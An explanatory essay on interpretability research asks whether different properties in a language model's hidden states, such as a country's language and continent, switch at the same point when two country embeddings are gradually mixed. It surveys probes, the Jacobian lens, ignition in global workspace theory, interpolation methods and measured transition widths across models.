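# Whether different properties in a language model's hidden states switch at the same point

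## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It converts each word into a long list of numbers and revises that list many times before making a prediction. These lists carry information about the word. For example, a researcher can often work out from the list for "Portugal" that the country is in Europe and that its people speak Portuguese.

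An experimenter can also blend two such lists. In the sentence "My cousin is moving to Portugal", they can replace the numbers that enter the model for "Portugal" with a mixture of 95 per cent Portugal and 5 per cent Argentina, then 90 and 10, and so on until only Argentina is left. At the start of the series, the model's internal state should represent the language as Portuguese and the continent as Europe. At the end, it should represent them as Spanish and South America. Each property has to switch somewhere in between, and the two may switch at the same mixture or at different ones.

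If language and continent change at different mixtures, then for part of the series the internal state combines them in a way that fits neither country. For this pair, the two possible combinations are Spanish with Europe, which fits Spain, and Portuguese with South America, which fits Brazil. So a state in between could coherently describe a third country.

### Hidden states, probes and sweeps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. The *hidden state* is the vector (list of numbers) that the model holds at one layer and one token position (a place in the sequence of tokens). "Portugal" in the example sentence has a separate hidden state at every layer. Many papers call this the *residual stream activation*, because each layer adds its result to a running total.

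A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read one property from hidden states. To build a probe for language, an experimenter collects hidden states at many country names, labels each with the country's language, and fits weights that separate Portuguese from Spanish. The experimenter can train a second probe on the same states, labeled by continent. Each probe turns a new hidden state into a number, its readout. A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it.

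The *mixing coefficient* α is the share of Argentina in the mixture, so α = 0 is pure Portugal and α = 1 is pure Argentina. A *sweep* is a series of runs in which α goes from 0 to 1 while everything else stays fixed. The *carrier sentence* is the fixed text around the mixed word. A *trial* is one sweep for one pair of countries in one carrier sentence.

The *transition point* is the value of α at which a readout is halfway between its values at the two ends. The *transition width* is the change in α over which the readout goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its range. Both follow from a standard S-shaped curve, the four-parameter logistic:

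f(α) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀)))

Here y_min and y_max are the levels at which the curve flattens out, β is its steepness, and α₀ is the transition point, provided the curve has flattened out by both ends of the sweep. The curve passes 10 per cent of its range at α₀ − ln 9/β and 90 per cent at α₀ + ln 9/β, so the width between those points is ln 81/β, or about 4.39/β. A steepness of 40 gives a width of 0.11, while a steepness of 5 gives 0.88, which is most of the sweep and hardly a transition.

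*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) fits the same curve to the accuracy of linear probes, but with layer depth on the horizontal axis, so the midpoint is a layer and the width is a number of layers. Its midpoint marks the depth at which a property becomes readable, whereas a transition point in α is the amount of Argentina needed to displace Portugal. The same algebra applies to both. The preprint's empirical results call for more caution, because the abstract reports 11 models and seven probing tasks, while the body reports 12 models and three tasks.

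### The J-lens and the J-space

A probe needs labels, and the choice of labels determines what it can find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a readout that needs no labels, called the Jacobian lens or *J-lens*. It takes a hidden state and produces a ranked list of the words which that state makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. For the hidden state at "Portugal", we would hope to find words such as "Portuguese" and "Europe" near the top.

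The method starts from a small nudge. Change the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t very slightly, and the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer states at that position and at later ones. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, holds the proportions. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to voice a concept with the use that this one prompt happens to make of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over positions and over a thousand prompts:

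J_ℓ = E_{t, t′ ≥ t, prompt} [ ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} ]

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last step, which normalises the result and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W_U to obtain a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

Each token thus has its own direction in the space of hidden states, called its J-lens vector, which is a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. An experimenter can measure how far a state points along each of the vectors for "Portuguese" and "Spanish", and track both numbers as α rises.

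The *J-space* is the set of states you can build by adding a few J-lens vectors with weights of zero or more. "A few" usually means at most 25, roughly the number the team found active at any one time. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest point in that set. This part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, so most of what a model represents lies outside the J-space.

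In roughly the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise. The basic lens also has vectors only for single tokens. "South America", the continent at the Argentine end of the example, takes at least two tokens, so it has no vector unless the experimenter uses one of the extensions for longer phrases.

### What a shared transition could mean

"Language and continent switch at the same point" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not settle the others. Suppose an experimenter runs the sweep in three carrier sentences and finds the transition point for language at 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The invented figures below show three possible sets of results for continent.

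| Transition point | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Continent, equal on average only | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Continent, varying with language only | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Continent, switching with language every time | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

When the transition points are equal only on average, the transition point for language in a given sentence does not help predict the one for continent. Two unconnected mechanisms would produce this pattern if neither was biased towards either country.

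When the two thresholds vary together, a sentence that delays one property's switch also delays the other's. In the table, the continent always switches 0.10 later. This pattern suggests that something common to both properties, perhaps how strongly the sentence calls for a European country, moves both thresholds, even though they differ.

A joint jump within a single trial is a stronger claim. It means that in each sweep the two readouts switch at the same step, and no mixture produces a state that reads as both Spanish and European. This implies that the two readouts have the same average transition point and that their transition points vary together if they vary at all, but neither is enough to show a joint jump. Even matching midpoints in every sentence aren't enough, because both readouts could change gradually around the same midpoint. Averaging over sentences makes jumps hard to see,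 because sharp steps at different values of α average out to a gradual slope.

### Ignition in the brain

Research on consciousness partly motivates the question. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and largely independently. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the later, neuronal version, in which a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all the processors can read. It enters by *ignition*, in which activity above a threshold suddenly amplifies itself and spreads widely, while weaker activity dies away.

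Applying this to Portugal and Argentina is an inference. If one content enters as a whole, and the processes that handle language and continent both read from it, both properties should switch at the same moment. The experiments on people test whether a content enters at all, and seldom test its properties separately.

In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds, then masked it with letters after a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds. The share of trials on which people reported seeing the digit followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds and changing little on either side. Scalp electrodes recorded an early response, the N2, that grew with the delay but did not follow this curve. A later response, the P3, followed the curve, with a sharp divergence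 from about 270 milliseconds after the digit appeared.

That experiment also provides a human precedent for comparing two transition points, because on every trial participants both compared the digit with five and rated how visible it had been. The average thresholds were close, at 40.8 milliseconds for the comparison and 43.9 for visibility, and they were strongly correlated across people (r² = 0.747 after the team excluded one outlier). That correlation does not show that the two responses changed together on single trials. At delays of 50 and 66 milliseconds, people who reported not seeing the digit still compared it with five more accurately than chance. Del Cul and colleagues take the parallel curves as a sign of one major transition that affects many processes at once. That seems fair, but some processes can evidently occur before the transition.

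Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* that an S-shaped average does not prove that anything jumps. Brain activity that rises steeply but smoothly with the stimulus gives the same average as activity that is either high or low. The two can be told apart by the variability between trials, which peaks near the threshold if the same faint stimulus sometimes produces high activity and sometimes low. The team played vowels in noise to 20 people and found this peak in variability in activity later than about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound. The split into high and low responses also appeared when the listeners had no task to perform on the sounds, so the act of reporting is unlikely to explain it. This test can't be applied directly to a language model, because the same input gives the same hidden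 state on every run (rounding aside), so the variation has to come from changing the carrier sentence.

Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, describe a possible mechanism for an abrupt switch. In their simulation of 40 areas of the macaque cortex, activity in the primary visual area grew roughly in proportion to the stimulus. Frontal and parietal areas instead either reached a sustained high state after about 200 milliseconds or fell back to baseline, even when runs differed only in random noise. A simplified model with a single area has two stable levels of activity and an unstable level between them. If activity has passed the unstable level when the stimulus ends, it climbs to the high state; otherwise it decays. This mechanism depends on feedback loops, and a transformer has none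 within a single pass through its layers, so a jump in a hidden state would need another cause.

Not all the human evidence favours ignition. The Cogitate Consortium (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested preregistered predictions on 256 people and found a general lack of ignition when a stimulus disappeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) treats this as a real absence because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the stimulus appeared; proponents of the workspace theory have published a different reading. According to *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), which describes a related design for monkeys and mice, the theory makes no strong prediction about the disappearance of a stimulus, because it is unclear whether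 the animal notices it. The consortium also found that the prefrontal cortex carried only limited information about certain dimensions of what people consciously saw. This result bears more directly on language and continent because, if it holds up, a content can enter the workspace without all its properties being represented equally strongly there.

### Jumps inside language models

The other motivation, unrelated to consciousness, comes from *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues moved a model's hidden state in a straight line from one prompt's hidden state to another's. For prompts with dissimilar continuations, the output stayed nearly constant, changed abruptly, and then stayed nearly constant again.

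Gurnee and colleagues later mixed pairs of country names at the input, much as in the Portugal example, and found that from the middle layers onward the hidden state was close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache count this as evidence for ignition in the model, but still list ignition among the things that remain "to be fully demonstrated".

Both experiments tracked a single quantity through each sweep. Janiak and colleagues measured the distance between outputs, and Gurnee and colleagues measured the position of the state between two countries. A state that has moved most of the way from Portugal to Argentina on such a measure might have changed its language and continent together, or one well before the other. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate curve for each property.

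## Building a graded series of inputs between two endpoints

Drawing those curves requires a series of inputs that changes in small, known steps. Some texts, such as a run of numbers, change gradually, but ordinary text seldom does. No word means 30 per cent Argentina, for example. Most experimenters have therefore created the steps by mixing the model's own vectors.

### Mixing two words at the input

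The vector that enters the model for a token is its *embedding*, which the model looks up in a fixed table. If e_A is the embedding of "Portugal" and e_B that of "Argentina", the mixture is

e(α) = (1 − α) e_A + α e_B

The experimenter replaces the country's embedding with e(α) and runs every layer as usual. The country experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used this method with 16 pairs of countries in 40 carrier sentences, for 640 trials. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, applied it to 50 pairs of objects, such as apples and bananas. For each pair, they asked about one property that both objects have, one that neither has, and one unique to each object.

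With this method, the whole model processes the mixture, and the rest of the sentence stays the same. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the mixed country name depends only on that name and the text before it.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that runs between two categories. In small transformers trained for the purpose, the experimenters averaged the embeddings in each category and tested points along the line between the two averages, each in 128 contexts. Averaging removes the quirks of single words, but it suits the country test less well because an average over European countries has no single language.

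### Mixing hidden states, and why the mixture must enter early

Janiak and colleagues mixed one step later. They took the hidden states after the first layer, at the last token of each prompt, and replaced the state in a run on prompt A with

h(α) = h_A + α (h_B − h_A)

for 50 evenly spaced values of α. The remaining layers then ran normally. The two prompts can differ in more than one word, because a hidden state already contains some of its context. But everything before the last token still comes from prompt A. That is harmless when the prompts differ only in their last token. For the 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts that the team also tried, α = 1 puts B's state into A's context, so that end of the sweep isn't a real run on B. A country sweep avoids the problem by keeping the carrier sentence the same.

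Wherever the mixture enters, it has to enter before the layer that the experimenter reads. Suppose someone mixes two hidden states and applies a linear probe, with weights w and offset b, at the same layer. The probe's score is

w·h(α) + b = (1 − α)(w·h_A + b) + α (w·h_B + b)

This is a straight line for every property, with its halfway point at α = 0.5. Language and continent would appear to switch at the same point, even though no part of the model had processed the mixture.

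Converting the scores to probabilities doesn't help, because the conversion itself makes the curve S-shaped. The probability passes 50 per cent where the score is zero, so a language score that runs from −2 to 6 crosses at α = 0.25, while a continent score that runs from −6 to 2 crosses at 0.75. The properties seem to switch far apart, but again the model contributes nothing to this result. Reading at the same layer can therefore suggest either that the properties switch at the same point or that they switch at different points.

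Mixing later also leaves fewer layers in which a switch could develop. When Janiak and colleagues mixed after the seventh layer of a 28-layer model, they still found a jump, but it was smoother.

### Mixing only one component

An experimenter can also move part of the hidden state and leave the rest alone:

h(α) = h_A + α P (h_B − h_A)

Here P is a projection, a matrix that keeps the part of a state along chosen directions and sets the rest to zero. If P keeps only the directions that distinguish Portuguese from Spanish, the edit moves the language part of the state towards Argentina's and leaves the rest as it was for Portugal. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar method, but made the full change in one step. They measured a state's coordinates along two J-lens vectors, swapped the two numbers, and left the part of the state at right angles to both vectors unchanged. Moving each coordinate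 only a fraction α of the way to its swapped value would make the edit graded.

Component mixing is less suited to the basic sweep than to testing whether a change in language also changes the continent. Its result depends on having found the right directions, and the edited state may combine features that no text would produce together.

### The length of a mixture

Mixing changes the length of a vector as well as its direction. If both embeddings have length r and the angle between them is θ, then

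‖e(α)‖ = r √( (1 − α)² + α² + 2α(1 − α) cos θ )

The midpoint between two embeddings of length r separated by an angle θ has length r cos(θ/2), which is about 0.71r if they are orthogonal. Inputs near the middle of the sweep, where one would look for the switch, are therefore unusual in length as well as in meaning.

Transformers partly correct for the mixture's shorter length. In most current designs, each layer's components work on a copy of the hidden state rescaled to a standard size, so the first layer's computation depends on the mixture's direction and hardly on its length. The layer then adds its output to the original, unscaled vector. If that vector is 0.71 times as long, the same output is about 1.4 times as large relative to it. States in the middle of the sweep could change faster than those at the ends for this reason alone.

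Janiak and colleagues are less worried about length. They note that hidden states lie close to the surface of a sphere, and argue that most straight-line mixtures stay near it because the space has so many dimensions. This seems to need the further assumption that the two states point in similar directions, since unrelated directions in such a space are nearly orthogonal, and the midpoint of two orthogonal states keeps only 71 per cent of their length. With a cosine of 0.9 between the states, the midpoint keeps 97 per cent. Two states from the same carrier sentence may well be that close, which an experimenter can easily check.

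The simplest remedy is to renormalise, that is, to stretch each mixture back to length r. Spherical interpolation instead moves along the arc between the two embeddings in equal angles:

e(α) = [ sin((1 − α)θ) e_A + sin(αθ) e_B ] / sin θ

The table compares the methods for two orthogonal embeddings of length 1.

| α | Length of plain mixture | Angle from A, plain or renormalised | Angle from A, spherical |
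|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 6° | 9° |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 18° | 22.5° |
| 0.40 | 0.72 | 34° | 36° |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 45° | 45° |

For embeddings of equal length, renormalised and spherical mixtures pass through the same vectors in the same order, and only the value of α for each vector differs. Choosing one over the other can therefore widen or narrow the gap between two transition points, but it can't close the gap or reverse their order. Replacing plain mixtures with renormalised ones, however, changes the vectors the model receives. The experiments above all used plain mixtures, so repeating a sweep with renormalised ones would be a useful check.

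Embeddings of unequal length cause a separate problem. If Argentina's embedding is twice as long as Portugal's and orthogonal to it, the mixture points equally towards both countries at α = 0.33 rather than 0.5, so every property would tend to switch early. To prevent this, the experimenter can scale both embeddings to length 1, mix them, and rescale the result to a length that changes linearly with α from ‖e_A‖ to ‖e_B‖, which leaves both endpoints unchanged.

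### Mixtures that are not words

Even after these corrections, a mixture is still not the embedding of a word, and the model was trained almost entirely on word embeddings. This would matter less if embeddings lay on a smooth surface, so that points between two words resembled their neighbours. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether the neighbourhood of each token is relatively flat and smooth, and concluded that token embeddings violate this assumption. A straight line between two countries' embeddings may therefore cross regions that the model handles oddly.

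When Marro and colleagues asked models to repeat a word mixed from "apple" and "banana", the only likely answers had to do with apples or bananas, and the models accepted every mixture as a fruit. But when they asked for the mixture's most common colour, several models' answers went from red to green to yellow. An input in the middle of a sweep can therefore produce an answer that neither endpoint produces, which is a problem for a test in which the model might read a mixture of two countries as Spain or Brazil. Probes have the same problem because the experimenter trains them on real country names and then applies them to mixtures.

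### Weakening a word instead of replacing it

An experimenter can instead start from Portugal and gradually take it away. Rahbar did this at six levels of signal strength s, from 0 to 1, in three ways:

- masking, which replaces each content token by a blank with probability 1 − s;
- noise, which adds random numbers with standard deviation (1 − s)σ_max to the embeddings;
- word replacement, which swaps content words for random words of the same part of speech at rate 1 − s.

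A sweep like this ends with Portugal absent rather than replaced by Argentina, so no second country competes with the first. It can still test whether language and continent become readable at the same strength, much as masked digits were used to test human observers.

Masking and replacement are also graded only on average, since a single country name is either present or absent. Noise can be varied gradually, but Rahbar's version keeps the full embedding even at s = 0. The maximum noise matches the spread of the embedding table, so it should be about as long as a typical embedding and nearly orthogonal to it. Their sum would be roughly 45° from the embedding of "Portugal" and about 90° from those of most other words, so the country may still be recognisable. Shrinking the embedding as the noise grows would remove the signal properly.

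Marro and colleagues devised a gentler way to weaken a word, which they call changing its duration. In attention, the step by which each position gathers information from others, they multiply the weight of token k by a duration d_k:

weight_k = d_k exp(q·k_k/√n) / Σ_j d_j exp(q·k_j/√n)

Attention compares the vectors q and k_k, which each have n dimensions. Setting every token's duration to 1 gives ordinary attention. The team reduced durations to as little as 0.1, and as the four words in "apple apple apple apple" got shorter, Llama 3 counted four, three, two and finally one. Shortening a word's duration leaves its embedding unchanged, so an experimenter using this method should read a position after the word, where information about the word can only have arrived through attention.

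### Series made of real inputs

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest showing a model real stimuli of graded strength, such as one image at varying contrast. If ignition occurs, early-layer responses should rise steadily with stimulus strength, while J-space representations should switch on at a threshold.

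The nearest equivalent in text is to vary the evidence. A passage could give ten clues about an unnamed country, with k pointing to Argentina and the rest to Portugal, so that α = k/10. Every input is then ordinary text, which avoids the problem of vector length. However, the clues are unlikely to be equally strong, and they can determine which property switches first. If "people there speak Spanish" is introduced early in the series and "it lies south of Brazil" late, language will probably switch first because of the order the experimenter chose.

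Numbers look like a safer choice because 9, 10 and 11 are equally spaced. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how evenly models represent numbers. This single-author preprint has preregistered hypotheses and covers six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Phi 3.5, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B.

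Cacioli placed each number from 4 to 20 in four carrier sentences, averaged the hidden states for that number, and measured the distance between every pair of averages. He then compared two predictions of these distances. The continuous prediction is |log x_i − log x_j|, and the other adds 1 to this when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of a boundary at 10. Each prediction's score is its rank correlation with the measured distances. The "gain" is how much adding the boundary improves the score, averaged over the middle layers.

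| Series | Boundary | Gain, range over the six models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 20 | 10 | 0.023 to 0.087 |
| 70 to 130 | 100 | 0.162 to 0.476 |
| 11 to 19 (control) | 15 | below zero in all six |
| 130 to 170 (control) | 150 | 0.012 to 0.042 |
| −20 to 100 °C | hot/cold, about 22 °C | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| Made-up words, order explained | matching position | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Made-up words, no order given | matching position | −0.023 to 0.004 |

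At 10 and at 100, the prediction with a boundary fit better in all of these layers in every model. The hidden states for 9 and 10 were also 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for other neighbouring numbers, while the same ratio at 15 was close to 1.

The evidence for a break looks solid at 100 but is weaker at 10 than the unanimous result suggests. The instruction-tuned Llama gained 0.023 at 10 and 0.017 at 150, where no break was expected, while Mistral gained 0.060 at 10 and 0.042 at 150. Cacioli suspects that some of the effect at 100 carries over into the series around 150. However, the continuous prediction already fitted the numbers around 10 well, which left little room for a gain.

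Cacioli attributes the breaks to the form of the input, not to knowledge of categories. Most of the models use an extra token for each extra digit. Llama 3 uses one token each for 9, 10, 99 and 100 and still shows both breaks, so a change in written form seems to be enough to produce them. Only Gemma and Qwen placed the divide at or near 10 when asked whether numbers had one digit or two. In the instruction-tuned Llama, pushing hidden states along the direction that separates the two groups had an effect in early layers but hardly any in the middle layers, where the geometry is clearest.

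The temperature series is the main evidence that a category alone produces no break, but it is not a strong test. Cacioli concedes that the line between hot and cold is fuzzy. The temperatures also cross from negative to positive and from two digits to three, so breaks caused by how the numbers are written may have hidden a break between hot and cold.

Two properties could both jump at 10 merely because the numeral gets longer. Their jumps would then coincide even without a shared change in how the model interprets the input. Keeping the number of digits constant avoids the known breaks, and a control series such as 11 to 19 can reveal others.

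### Choosing words, steps and checks

For the country test, mixing embeddings at one position is probably the best starting point. It is simplest when each country's name is a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues chose their countries to meet this condition. Marro and colleagues dropped any pair whose two sentences differed in token count, which excluded even the cats and dogs pair for Llama 2 and Phi 3. Requiring single-token names favours common ones, so the results may not apply to less familiar countries.

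Sweeps have typically had 40 or 50 steps, about 0.02 apart. Rahbar's six levels would be too coarse here, since two properties could switch at well-separated points that both fall between the same two levels. A compromise that takes less compute is to run a coarse sweep first and then add steps where the readouts change.

The endpoints should be checked before the intermediate inputs are analysed. At α = 0 and α = 1, the modified run should reproduce the hidden states of an ordinary run on each sentence; if it doesn't, the code is wrong. The model should also give the right language and continent for both countries when asked, and the probes should classify both correctly in that carrier sentence. If a probe classifies "Portugal" as Spanish-speaking at α = 0, the trial has no language switch to locate. These checks can remove a lot of data. In an experiment on addition, Marro and colleagues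 kept only the sums that a model got right before any change to the input, which left 68 per cent of trials overall and under 20 per cent for Llama 2.

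## Checking that the hidden state switches at all, and at which layer

Once both endpoints pass these checks, the experimenter still has to check whether anything switches between them. If the hidden state moves in proportion to α, language and continent will agree only because neither has really switched, as when a probe reads the mixture before any layer has processed it. The hidden state can move this way at some layers and switch sharply at others, so the experimenter has to check each layer.

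### Plateaus and stable regions

Reports of such jumps in language models go back to at least 2024. Janiak and colleagues credit Heimersheim and Mendel with finding that GPT-2's output changes unevenly as one hidden state moves towards another. Their own experiment measures how far the output has moved from its starting point. If F(α) is the final layer's state when the mixture enters after the first layer, the curve is

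d(α)/d(1), where d(α) = ‖F(α) − F(0)‖

A straight line means the output changes at a constant rate. A jump appears as a steep rise between two flat stretches, or plateaus. The hidden states that produce one plateau form a *stable region*, where small changes to the hidden state barely alter the output.

Janiak and colleagues began with six pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The prompts in each pair differed only in the last word. Ending "The house at the end of the street was" with "very" or "in" gave two plateaus with a jump between them. Sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line. The team concludes that prompts with different meanings occupy different stable regions and that similar prompts share one.

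The examples fit at least as well with a narrower conclusion, that the jump may depend more on what the model is about to predict than on meaning. One of the "dissimilar" pairs ends in "call her" and "call him", which are close in meaning, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second. This is a reason to read the hidden state at the country's name as well as the output. After "My cousin is moving to Portugal", the next token is probably a full stop, and it would be for Argentina too.

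The larger test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, with two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and three Qwen2 models (0.5 to 7 billion). The rise was steeper in larger models. It also grew steeper during training. In OLMo models with random weights, the curve was close to a straight line, and the steepening levelled off sooner in the 1-billion model than in the 7-billion one. The team found the same trend in the maximum slope for each pair, which doesn't depend on where the jump falls. This suggests that the median curve didn't steepen merely because the jumps for different pairs had moved closer together.

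The straight line in untrained models suggests that the architecture alone does not produce the jump, so an experimenter can run the country test's sweep on a copy of the model with random weights as a control. It also helps to check each new model for the jump before relying on it, because Janiak and colleagues saw similar jumps in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they do not explain the exception.

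### How a jump builds up over the layers

A jump of this kind involves many units changing, rather than one flipping from off to on. In Qwen2-0.5B, a sweep between two dissimilar prompts seemed to cross a single boundary, while hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates (units that scale parts of its computation) changed sign.

In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the plateaus form gradually. After the mixture enters, each layer flattens them a little more and steepens the rise between them. The effect depends mostly on how many layers lie between where the mixture enters and where the experimenter reads the state, although early layers contribute more than late ones. This fits the smoother jump that Janiak and colleagues found when they mixed after the seventh layer.

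Besides attention, each transformer layer has an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. In GPT-2 Large, holding the attention outputs at their average over the sweep has little effect on the curve, while holding the MLP outputs at theirs removes the plateaus. The MLPs are also most sensitive to small changes in their input near the jump.

The plateaus persist in a version of GPT-2 Large without the usual rescaling step, even when the sweep keeps the mixtures from becoming shorter than the endpoints. The jump therefore probably doesn't happen only because plain mixtures are shorter. However, this version started as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so its MLPs may have learned to do what the rescaling did.

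A simple model shows how many small steps can add up to a jump. Suppose each layer receives a state that is a share s of the way from Portugal to Argentina and returns a state at share g(s). The function g leaves 0, 1 and one point in between unchanged, and at that middle point its slope is m. After N layers the slope there is

m × m × … × m = m^N

If m = 1.1, each layer changes the curve only slightly, but the slope reaches 6.7 after 20 layers and 45 after 40. On the logistic curve, these slopes correspond to transition widths of about 0.16 and 0.02. So a transformer can produce an abrupt switch without the feedback loops that the simulated macaque cortex depended on.

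In this model, the transition point is the middle value that g leaves unchanged. If the layers moved the whole state together, language and continent would share a transition point. If separate groups of MLP units handled the two properties, each could have its own g and its own transition point. The results from GPT-2 Large are compatible with both possibilities, since the measured distances combine everything in the state.

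### The country sweep, layer by layer

The country experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* followed the hidden state itself. The 40 carrier sentences included "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", with the mixture of two countries in the blank. For each of the 640 trials, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the mixed name in every layer and calculated its *projection share*, which is how far it lies along the line between the two pure states:

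s(α) = (h(α) − h_A)·(h_B − h_A) / ‖h_B − h_A‖²

Here h_A and h_B are the states for the two unmixed countries in the same sentence and at the same layer. The share is therefore exactly 0 at one end of the sweep and 1 at the other.

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, a third of the way through the model, the share stayed near one extreme until α reached a threshold, then switched sharply to the other. The switch remained about as sharp in the later layers.

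The team's other measurements also point to layer 38, because J-lens readouts start to make sense at about that depth. Those measurements all rely on the lens, so they might only show where the lens begins to work. The projection share doesn't use the lens, so its agreement with them is evidence that the model's own processing changes around there.

The change happens over a range of layers, so giving a single layer number makes it seem more sudden than it is. Gurnee and colleagues also measured the transition width for each prompt, which fell steeply over roughly layers 21 to 42. Layer 38 is near the end of that range. This narrowing looks like the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large.

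To measure the width of the transition, the team split each hidden state into the component along the J-lens vectors for the two countries and what remained after removing the 16 strongest J-lens vectors at that position. The transition narrowed with depth in both parts, but it was consistently somewhat narrower in the J-space part and reached its minimum width there at an earlier layer.

This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring separate curves for different contents of one state. It shows that two parts of a state can respond differently to the same sweep, but not that they switch at different mixtures, because the team reports the widths of the transitions and not the transition points. The comparison is also uneven, because one part consists of two vectors for the country names and the other contains almost everything else. A wide transition in that remainder could come from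 several properties that each switch sharply at different values of α, or from a single property that changes slowly.

In the first few layers, the J-lens ranks neither country's name highly. A little deeper, the names appear when the input is nearly pure but not when it is an even mixture. By layer 38, one of the two names appears even for the most ambiguous mixtures. In earlier layers, an experimenter using J-lens words as readouts would have little to read in the middle of the sweep, where the switch should be.

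Finally, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the hidden state in a single trial represents one country or a mixture. For each pair, they found the value of α at which the average response was most ambiguous, then looked at the projection shares of all trials at that value. In early layers, the shares clustered near 0.5, as they would if the state reflected the mixture. About halfway through the model, the shares in the J-space part had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1, while many trials still had intermediate shares in the rest of the state. By the middle of the layers with meaningful J-lens readouts, the shares had split in both parts, more cleanly in the J-space part.

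The logic is the same as in the experiment with vowels in noise, except that here the variation comes from the carrier sentences. It also reveals something about the thresholds. On a logistic curve, a trial has a share between 0.1 and 0.9 only if its transition point lies within half a width of the chosen α. Suppose the width is 0.10 and the transition points follow a normal distribution around that α:

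| Standard deviation of transition points | Trials with a share between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.20 | 20% |

A clean split therefore needs thresholds that vary between sentences by more than the width of the transition, so the cleaner split in the J-space part could come from narrower transitions, more varied thresholds, or both. The variation between sentences also makes it possible to test whether the language and continent thresholds vary together.

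### Widths in other models

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran their own version of the ignition test on four openly available models. Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. The other three are *looped*, meaning they pass the hidden state through the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is Ouro-2.6B after further training on about 8.3 million examples of maths, code, science and chat. Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers 16 times, with two layers before the core and two after it.

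| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers run in one pass | Transition width | Width in scrambled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 64 | 0.10 | not reported |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 | 192 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2.6 | 192 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5 | 68 | 0.76 | not reported |

A response that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 has a width of 0.80, because it takes 80 per cent of the sweep to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Huginn's width of 0.76 is close to that, so the model hardly shows a transition, and one of the paper's two summaries lists it as having none in the layers tested. Qwen's width of 0.10, about five steps in a 50-step sweep, suggests that the sharp switch in the country experiment is not limited to the model that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

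Wang and Reid found that looped models switch less sharply than the others, although theories of ignition in the brain, which rely on feedback, might suggest the opposite. But the models also differ in size and training. Qwen is about ten times as large as Ouro, and Janiak and colleagues found steeper jumps in larger models. Training evidently matters too, since Ouro's width fell from 0.55 to 0.20 with no change in architecture. Wang and Reid treat that drop as a lead to follow up because it rests on a single condition.

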